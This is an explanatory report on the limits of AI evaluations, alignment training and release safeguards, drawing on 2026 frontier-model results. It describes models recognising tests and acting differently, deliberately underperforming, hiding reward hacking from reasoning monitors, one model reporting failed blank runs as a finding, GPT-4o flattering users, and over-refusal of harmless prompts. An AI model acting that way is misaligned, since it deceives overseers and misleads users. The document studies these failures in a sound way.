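With 10,000 trials and no serious failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. For a model used a million times a day, that allows up to 300 serious failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from 300. If the tester had seen one failure, the bound would rise to about 4.7 in 10,000, or 470 failures a day.

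To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the tester would need three million clean trials. Bun's tests make nearly half that many checks in one run, and nobody has to read the results. A person who took one minute to judge each of three million answers would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Developers therefore often use another model as the grader. If that grader misses half of all failures, the limit from the original 10,000 trials doubles to 600 failures a day.

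These bounds are optimistic because they assume that the test inputs are a fair sample of real use. Suppose the evaluation contains only short questions, but 1% of real uses are long tasks in which the model runs commands. If one in twenty of those tasks goes seriously wrong, there will be 500 failures a day, well above the calculated bound of 300. A second evaluation with 100,000 short questions would lower the bound to 30 but still miss all 500 failures.

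People also use a model differently after release. Customers connect it to new tools, and some people search for requests that get around its safeguards. If one of them posts a method online, thousands of others can copy it within hours. The resulting failures are no longer independent, and the previous month's evaluation did not sample them.

A small test is still useful for finding common faults. If a model fails one time in a hundred, 300 trials will produce at least one failure with about 95% probability. Evaluations can therefore save time as the simple time model describes, by catching frequent and obvious failures before customers do. They provide much weaker evidence about rare failures, which may cause most of the harm when a model is widely used.

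### Scores that miss what customers need

Evaluations also have to measure the right thing. Researchers call an evaluation valid if its score supports the conclusion people draw from it. For example, a spelling test can accurately measure how well someone spells, but a high score doesn't support the conclusion that they would be a good novelist.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared benchmark scores with performance on its own staff's work. It gave models tasks such as planning research and designing graphics, then graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues point out that work at that level still fails the task, because a manager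 would send it back.

One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows why this kind of work needs a human grader. The model ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check for a finished report would have passed the experiment.

In November, Epoch tested newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two nearly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models tested met the employee standard. A company choosing between the two leaders by the index would not have seen this difference.

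The gap is partly a product of averaging. Epoch's index combines many benchmarks, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks it down by subject for the earlier pair. GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and has a record 170 in mathematics, but trails by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Grading also contributes, because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement.

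Epoch's tasks come from a single employer, so the 17 points may not carry over to a law firm or a hospital. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also tried to measure valuable work, using 206 tasks from 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design, and got a different ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though they call it bad at software engineering. Both rankings may be right for the tasks they used. The best evidence for a buyer is a trial on their own work, which the developer can't run before release.

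An evaluation can also lose its validity over time. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source programs, using each program's tests to check the fixes. OpenAI helped create the benchmark, and for a while nearly every developer quoted its scores. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's page on *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

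Those two faults push scores in opposite directions, because a model that remembers the published fix scores too high and one that finds a different but correct fix scores too low. Remembering the published fix can also help a model pass the faulty tests, since that is the fix they accept. A higher score may therefore mean that a model is a better programmer or only that it has seen more of the answers. The developer has to build a new test to find out which, and that takes time the old benchmark was supposed to save.

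### Models that recognise tests

The 3/n bound also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. Some Volkswagen diesel cars violated this assumption because the company's engineers had deliberately installed software that detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution until the test ended. A language model might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, because its training rewards answers that score well and the text of a test often looks different from an ordinary request.

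Test recognition can greatly weaken the statistical evidence. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test questions and always behaves well on those. Only 1,000 of 10,000 clean trials are then evidence of its normal behaviour. The upper bound on its failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000, which is 3,000 failures a day at a million uses a day. If the model recognises every test, the trials put no upper bound on its failure rate in use, however many the tester runs.

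Researchers have seen the beginnings of this in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Some models try to work out what an evaluation is for and how its graders will score them, then aim to satisfy the graders instead of doing the task. This can also make a model look worse than it is. In tests for deliberate underperformance, a model has sometimes concluded that the testers wanted it to do badly, and done so. Models may also treat a scenario as a game or simulation and do things that they might not do for a real user. When models recognise a test, the results are therefore harder to interpret, but not always too favourable.

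Developers address the problem in their own safety documents. In a pilot report on the risks from its models, Anthropic (2025) considered whether deception could distort its evidence. It relied partly on the models' limited ability to reason subtly about evaluations, an argument that weakens as models become more capable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

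The obvious remedy is to make tests look like real use, for example by building them from past conversations, with users' permission. This works reasonably well for questions and answers but less well for agents, because a realistic test of whether an agent will misuse a bank account needs a convincing imitation of a bank. Better imitations make each trial more expensive, and the bound depends on running a great many trials.

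### Reading a model's reasoning

If a model's answers are unreliable evidence, a developer can also read its reasoning. A model that plans to cheat on a task often writes the plan down, where a person or another model can read it. This check is quick and inexpensive, but it depends on the written reasoning being accurate, and training can make it less so.

In one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts reach the model's written reasoning, so the model lost points for mentioning a shortcut as well as for taking one. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's report. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

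Meanwhile, signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If those signs track the actual number, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start, there were 1,260 by the end, and the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459. Anyone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have thought the problem had more than halved.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which the scoring system could not see the reasoning. In the comparison run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty is the likely cause of the change in the affected run. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses this result to explain why Google does not penalise what its models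 write in their reasoning.

A penalty can have this effect even when it isn't aimed at shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which openly available models learned to cheat on programming tasks. Some runs included a common penalty that keeps a model's outputs close to those it produced before this training. The models in those runs still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. The penalty may have preserved the honest-sounding reasoning that the original model would have written, even as the rewards taught the model to cheat.

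Some models can control what they write in their reasoning better than others. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew when it was released because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet. A developer who relied on reading that model's reasoning would have been using an untested check.

### Looking inside and watching after release

Some researchers reply that assurance could rest on interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model, instead of on the model's answers and written reasoning. If researchers could find the internal pattern that appears when a model recognises a test, they could suppress it, run the test again and see whether the behaviour changes. This would directly address the weakness in the 3/n bound, and would be much harder for a model to evade than a list of suspicious words.

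Researchers can't easily prove that they have missed nothing. If they find a pattern linked to deception, the developer has something to investigate, but if they find none, they may have looked for the wrong pattern. They also need known examples of deception to check their tools against, and examples made in a laboratory may differ from real cases. Interpretability can already add evidence to an evaluation, though it can't yet replace one. In October 2026, METR, an independent evaluation group, judged that Anthropic's risk report, which drew on several kinds of evidence, was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

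Monitoring offers more immediate help. It covers real use, so the sample is as large as the product's traffic and comes from the right conditions. Suppose the earlier model, with 300 serious failures in a million daily uses, has a monitor that catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on one use in a thousand. The monitor would flag about 1,270 cases a day, 270 of them real. Reading all the flagged cases at five minutes each would take 106 hours, a full day's work for about 13 people. By comparison, an evaluation of 10,000 questions would find about three such failures on average, and only if the questions resembled real use.

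However, the monitor has to work even if the model tries to undermine it. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. This is encouraging, but the result comes from an evaluation with the same limits as the others. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026).

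In the simple time model, monitoring mostly reduces R, because developers learn about a failure within hours and can start repairing it. They can then release with less checking beforehand, as website operators do. This is sensible when the likely failures are badly formatted spreadsheets or clumsy refusals, which the developer can correct the next day, but not when an agent could send a customer's private files to a stranger, which a later repair can't undo.

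## Alignment training that makes a model easier to sell

Alignment training changes a model before release to try to prevent the bad behaviour that monitoring catches afterwards, and customers see the results in every answer. In 2022, OpenAI used the most common method to train a model whose answers people preferred to those of a model more than a hundred times its size. Three years later, the same method helped to produce a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

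### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word of text from the internet. This makes it good at continuing text, but not necessarily at following instructions. When researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with three more requests for stories, much as a web page might list one writing exercise after another.

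Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's opinions of a model's answers to train it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
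2. For each of 33,000 prompts, models wrote several answers and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. The team used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. The language model answered 31,000 more prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Nobody had to read these answers.

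A contractor who ranks four answers makes six comparisons at once. The reward model turns such comparisons into scores with this formula:

```
chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))
```

If answers A and B have the same score, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher than B, the chance is 73%, and if A scores three points higher, it is 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

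The reward model roughly estimates qualities that nobody has managed to specify, such as helpfulness. Its accuracy is limited by the human opinions it learns from. Contractors agreed about 73% of the time, and the team collected only one opinion for most comparisons.

The model can also learn the contractors' preferences too strongly. They were instructed to reward humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is why the finished model hedged so much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

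### What InstructGPT gained and lost

OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included some examples of good answers. In tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

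The improvement took little computing. The main reinforcement learning run for the largest model used less than 2% as much computing as pretraining GPT-3. Leike's estimate of 5 to 20% for the whole project is higher because it includes researchers and contractors.

InstructGPT's results on toxic language suggest that its training mostly taught it to follow instructions. When a prompt asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's.

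The training also lowered the model's scores on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), a test of common sense (HellaSwag) and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. With this mixture, InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but trailed it on the other three. The team also tried a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, but this lowered the reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

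OpenAI needed nine months to align GPT-3, later cut to about three, and computing caused little of the delay. Leike explains in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that the steps happen one after another and each usually takes several attempts, so the delays add up. Leike expected that people would need help from other AI systems on tasks they struggle to judge, and the tools for that were still being developed.

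InstructGPT is good evidence that alignment can improve a product, but weaker evidence that it can speed up a release. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 when it did this work, so customers could use that model in the meantime.

### The case for a negative tax

AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* argues that alignment is probably essential to staying competitive. AE Studio does alignment research and wrote the essay in early 2025, when many US policymakers feared that safety work would slow American companies down. Its main evidence is RLHF, which researchers developed to make models less harmful. The leading developers all adopted it because they could not compete without it.

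The essay compares alignment to the F-16 fighter. A group of designers insisted on a light, agile aircraft, but military leaders wanted heavy, well-armed ones and dismissed the idea as naive. Air forces around the world later bought the F-16 because it performed better, whether or not they shared the designers' theories. AE Studio expects buyers to choose aligned AI for similar reasons once reliable decisions make money. It also wants governments to fund neglected alignment research, which is the kind of work it does.

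Other supporters speak of "alignment windfalls", investments that a company expects to help align future, far more powerful AI and to raise its profits within three to twelve months. For example, scientists may stake their reputations on an AI research assistant's answers. Its maker can split each question into small steps that a person can check, which makes the system easier to supervise and is also what the customers are paying for. Companies can only pursue the windfalls they know about, so finding and publicising new ones could change what they build. Governments could create more by making unsafe designs expensive.

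A related argument is that customers often pay for constraints. A pretrained model can write almost any kind of text, most of it useless to any particular buyer. Training narrows the range to text that is worth more to buyers. A developer could also remove abilities that no company needs, such as planning billions of years ahead, without losing a sale.

Some people who make this argument add that developers can accept a small tax because a few large, cautious firms will dominate the market. Leike is less confident, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch to another. He thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. He points to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The rivals became more popular, though Leike notes that they also differed from DALL·E 2 in other ways.

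### Safer or more accurate?

AE Studio supports its case with ten research papers. The table sorts them by the main benefit in AE Studio's own summaries.

| Technique | Reported gain | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Small add-on model that corrects another model's answers | More helpful, harmless and honest answers | Safer |
| Training for several aims at once | More helpfulness, harmlessness and humour together | Safer |
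| Adjusting a model's internal features while it runs | More precise control | Depends on who is in control |
| Averaging a model's parameters from before and after RLHF | Less ability lost | Smaller tax |
| Small model that criticises other models' answers | Better criticism and corrections | More accurate |
| Having a model check its own reasoning | Better maths and common sense | More accurate |
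| Feedback on answers that draw on retrieved documents | Fewer invented facts | More accurate |
| Training on criticism of wrong solutions | Better maths from about 50,000 examples | More accurate |
| Marking each step of a solution right or wrong | Better maths | More accurate |
| Combining and refining draft answers | Better planning | More accurate |

Six of the ten mainly make a model more accurate, and only two clearly make it safer. Accuracy can matter for safety, as when a nurse asks about a dose. But a model that solves more maths problems is no less likely to help with fraud, and may do so more competently. The averaging paper is evidence against a negative alignment tax, because it proposes a way to reduce the loss of abilities that RLHF causes.

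### What the critics say

Critics of the negative-tax argument say it compares the wrong models. RLHF trains a pretrained model both to answer questions, which makes it more useful and perhaps more dangerous, and to refuse dangerous ones, which makes it safer and slightly less useful. To measure how the safety training affects usefulness, a developer would have to compare the released model with one trained only to be helpful. Critics expect the helpful-only model to be more useful, since customers often complain about refusals. The InstructGPT comparison can't settle this, because GPT-3 had neither kind of training.

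They also worry that the same techniques speed up AI development in general. One company can use RLHF to train a model that removes spam accounts from a website, and another can use it to train a spam account by rewarding messages that sound human and sell products. If the method makes every kind of AI more profitable, it attracts more money to AI, including to systems nobody knows how to align. The average alignment project may then be profitable while the fastest way to build very powerful AI remains unsafe.

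Another problem is that buyers reward only the alignment they notice. They can see whether a model follows instructions, but are much less likely to spot a deliberate, well-hidden security flaw in the code it writes. A developer that lets sales guide its training will therefore fix rude answers long before hidden flaws. RLHF may make this worse, because it trains a model to avoid only the actions that people recognise as bad.

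Supporters reply that companies will build more powerful AI anyway and will adopt profitable techniques. A safer method is therefore more likely to be used if it also improves the product than if it only adds costs. They also say they are looking for techniques whose safety and usefulness come from the same feature, so that a developer can't keep one and drop the other. RLHF doesn't meet that standard, as the spam example shows. AE Studio itself writes that RLHF has serious shortcomings, and it doesn't expect every alignment technique to pay for itself.

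The first reply explains why companies would adopt a profitable technique, but it doesn't show that the technique reduces the risks that worry the critics. Showing that requires measuring safety separately from general ability.

### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks allow gains in general ability to be presented as progress on safety, which is what the title means. The paper first gave each model a single score for general ability, using the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score was the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, and it captured about 71% of the variation in the results.

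Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 100% if the two rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. If the middle two of four models swap places between the ability and safety rankings, the correlation is 80%. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

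| Benchmark | A high score means that the model | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get round its training | −31.4% |
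| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks closely followed general ability. A developer could raise its scores on those by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. More able models did worse on others, including sycophancy.

How a benchmark scores answers can matter as much as what it tests. Ren and colleagues looked at two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. The other measure, which captures only the mismatch, had a correlation of 20.1%.

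If larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users are better off, even when the correlation is high. Ren and colleagues argue that this improvement would have come anyway, so researchers should spend their time on problems that remain or grow as models become more able. Their study undermines a company's use of its new, larger model's TruthfulQA score as evidence of its commitment to safety, but not the InstructGPT result, which compared models built on the same GPT-3.

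Later work found that scores for AI agents can mislead buyers in other ways. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The main score combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A program that labels every record "unsafe" catches all the unsafe ones, and 52.7% of its labels are correct, which gives it a score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower.

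Benchmarks also ranked the same models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first among 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18. A model scores as well on AgentHarm by failing at a harmful task as by refusing it, so weak models may look safer than they are.

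Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. The correlation between these two measures was −64% across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +2% across 18.

Other studies support the view that safety needs dedicated work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, finds that safety only partly improves along with ability. Safety training reduced agents' vulnerability more than gains in general ability would have predicted. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), two versions of Phi-4-Reasoning did well on reasoning benchmarks but significantly worse on safety tasks than models with safety training.

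### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, commercial feedback rewarded a defect, flattery, rather than just overlooking it. OpenAI was updating GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes to the model's training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

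As a made-up example, suppose the main reward scores an honest answer at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users rate the honest answer at 0.2 and the flattering one at 0.8.

| Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.72 |

Training favours honesty when users' ratings have a weight of 30%, and flattery when they have a weight of 50%. Starting from 30%, two changes that each add ten percentage points would together make training favour flattery, although either change alone would be harmless.

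Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more worried about tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. It gave the good test results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

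The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later, so the update was in use for about five days.

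In the simple time model, the redo time R looks small because OpenAI had an older version ready, as Airbus did with the A320's software. But R counts only the developer's time, not the effect on anyone who quit a job or stopped a treatment because a chatbot had praised the idea. OpenAI admitted that it had not fully recognised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

This case partly supports the critics. Users favoured the sycophancy in quick ratings, and trial users' approval persuaded OpenAI to release the update. But wider use exposed the problem within days, and user feedback was among the signals OpenAI was then monitoring. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with faults that users eventually notice, but it would do nothing about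 the hidden security flaw.

OpenAI also changed its release rules so that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the user trials look good. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy, said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and promised to list known limitations with each update. The new checks take a little longer, but the old ones had missed the model's sycophancy. The changes may not be enough, since experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy affected the whole industry and that fully addressing it would take more substantial changes to training.

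### What safety training costs newer models

Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, and safety training can badly damage that reasoning. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, further trained two versions of an openly available 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 harmful questions, one with short refusals and the other with answers that reasoned at length first. They then measured accuracy on three maths and science tests and counted harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

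| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With short refusals added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With long reasoning added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model much more accurate but also much more likely to answer harmful questions. Safety training on short refusals almost eliminated the harmful answers, but left the model less accurate than it was before reasoning training. Safety training on examples with long reasoning lowered accuracy by about seven points and removed only half of the harmful answers. On another model, the same method removed none of them and still lowered accuracy on a science test by eight points.

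The training lowered the model's performance but took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors. The method was crude because Huang and colleagues trained on safety examples alone, without mixing in the ordinary material that had reduced InstructGPT's performance losses.

More careful methods do much better. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier attempts to reduce the alignment tax left a slight loss. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained on safety and reasoning problems together and corrected the training whenever the two conflicted.

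Each training step moves the model's parameters in some direction. Imagine a model with only two parameters. Reasoning improves fastest in the direction (1, 0), which raises the first parameter. Safety improves fastest in the direction (−1, 2), which lowers the first parameter and so harms reasoning. The method removes the conflicting part and moves the model in the direction (0, 2). Safety still improves, though more slowly, and reasoning stays about the same if the step is small. Larger steps can still harm reasoning, so the method limits the loss of reasoning ability but doesn't guarantee that there is none.

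In a model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average on general tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The score on one programming test fell by six points. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the general average rose by half a point, but one more correct answer on the 30-question maths test it includes would have raised it by more than that. These results show that alignment training can leave general ability almost unchanged, but they are too noisy to show that it improves it. The largest model, with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge.

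Those averages leave out refusals of harmless requests, which customers would notice. Sun and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter model on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The model refused 4.7% of them before safety training and 47.7% afterwards. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3% but lowered safety by about three points. Ordinary requests seldom look so suspicious, so the rate in daily use would be lower. Even so, a developer that looked only at maths scores would have concluded that the safety training had not made the model less useful. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such failures, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

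Alignment training can also start earlier, during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models' misalignment scores fell from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it. If this works in larger models, developers might have less behaviour to correct in the months between pretraining and release.

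The best recent evidence for a negative alignment tax comes from OpenAI's attempt to replace refusals with safe partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe content by severity and credits any help the model can safely give. Someone who asks about a dangerous chemical reaction might get the general principle and a safety warning, without the quantities. OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way and compared it with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. GPT-5 was safer on questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and it was also more helpful. GPT-5 also differed from o3 in other ways, so that comparison alone can't show how much the training contributed, but OpenAI reports the same pattern in controlled experiments.

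## Safeguards and evaluations that decide whether a model is released

Alignment training doesn't fully prevent models from helping people do harm, so developers also put safeguards around their most capable models. Leading developers have published safety frameworks, policies for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. If a framework actually delays a release, finishing the safeguards sooner brings the release forward. Anthropic's 2026 releases are the best test of this idea. The company withheld one model from the public because of its hacking ability, then released an equally capable one with filters nine weeks later.

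### From threshold to decision

A framework controls release through a capability threshold, an evaluation, a required safeguard and a decision. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. To find out what a model can do, Anthropic has experts use a version without safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its June models describes a trial in which seven chemists had the model, three had only the internet, and outside experts graded their work.

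A model that crosses the threshold needs filters on requests, vetting for users who want an exemption, rewards for outsiders who find ways past the filters, and protection against theft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether to release the model.

Staff can work on the model and its safeguards at the same time, so the gate does not simply add to the schedule:

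```
release date = the later of (model ready, safeguards ready)
```

Suppose the model is ready on 1 April and the safeguards on 1 June. Each week saved on the safeguards then brings the release forward by a week, up to two months, while time saved on the model makes no difference. If the safeguards are instead ready on 1 March, only faster work on the model brings the release forward. This assumes that the developer won't release the model without the safeguards, and whether that holds depends on who can change the rules.

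### Who can change the rules

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to stop training a model past a certain threshold unless it was certain the model would be safe. Semafor reports that Anthropic dropped this pledge, partly because an executive saw no sense in the company binding itself "if competitors are blazing ahead". Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

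Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic can go ahead with a high-risk model by arguing that rivals' models create much of the danger anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the board and the trust must both approve any decision based on this argument. The policy requires an outside review only if a model could automate AI research and the public version of the risk report leaves out important details, though the trust can ask for a review at any time.

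Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. On 26 May, two weeks before its June release, it rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model met the April threshold if it could significantly help attackers such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. To meet the new one, it must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

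Anthropic judged that its June model did not cross the new threshold, but that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The model might have crossed the threshold under the old wording. The new wording is broader in one respect, because it includes weapons with effects comparable to Covid-19, while the old wording covered only far more destructive ones. Anthropic says the revision better matches the danger. It restricted the model's help with biology anyway, so the change may not have affected the release date.

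The judgement was close. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Six teams are a small sample, and Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weakness at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors.

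The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. An internal group advises, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board can overrule them. OpenAI may relax the requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework requires an internal governance body to approve a safety case before the general release of any model that reaches a "critical capability level." Neither framework gives a regulator or outside reviewer a veto, whereas in aviation an outside authority makes this decision.

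### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that protect important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

Anthropic states in a footnote that its decision to hold the model back "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy's four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not hacking. Anthropic's leaders could therefore have changed their minds without breaking the policy. They did set a public condition for the general release of models this capable, which was that the company first have safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse.

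### Did safeguards make Fable 5 possible?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Programs that connect to the model directly get a refusal unless their developers have turned on this fallback.

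Another safeguard limited help with building advanced AI models, and at first Anthropic did not tell users about these limits. Goldman (2026) reports that Anthropic abandoned the covert version a day after the launch. The company now uses a visible fallback for these requests too.

Anthropic launched the same underlying model under two names, which is the strongest evidence that safeguards made the release possible. Fable 5 has all the classifiers, while Mythos 5 has the hacking ones lifted and was available only to Glasswing partners. If Anthropic had decided that the hacking ability was harmless, it could have sold Mythos 5 to everyone. Mythos 5 also did slightly better than Mythos Preview on hacking tests, so the ability had not declined since April.

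Anthropic also acted as if it were waiting for the safeguards before launching. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It accepted classifiers that blocked many harmless requests, and the system card explains that it put coverage first "in order to launch Fable more quickly".

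With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks. Outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief testing period, and might have found one with more time.

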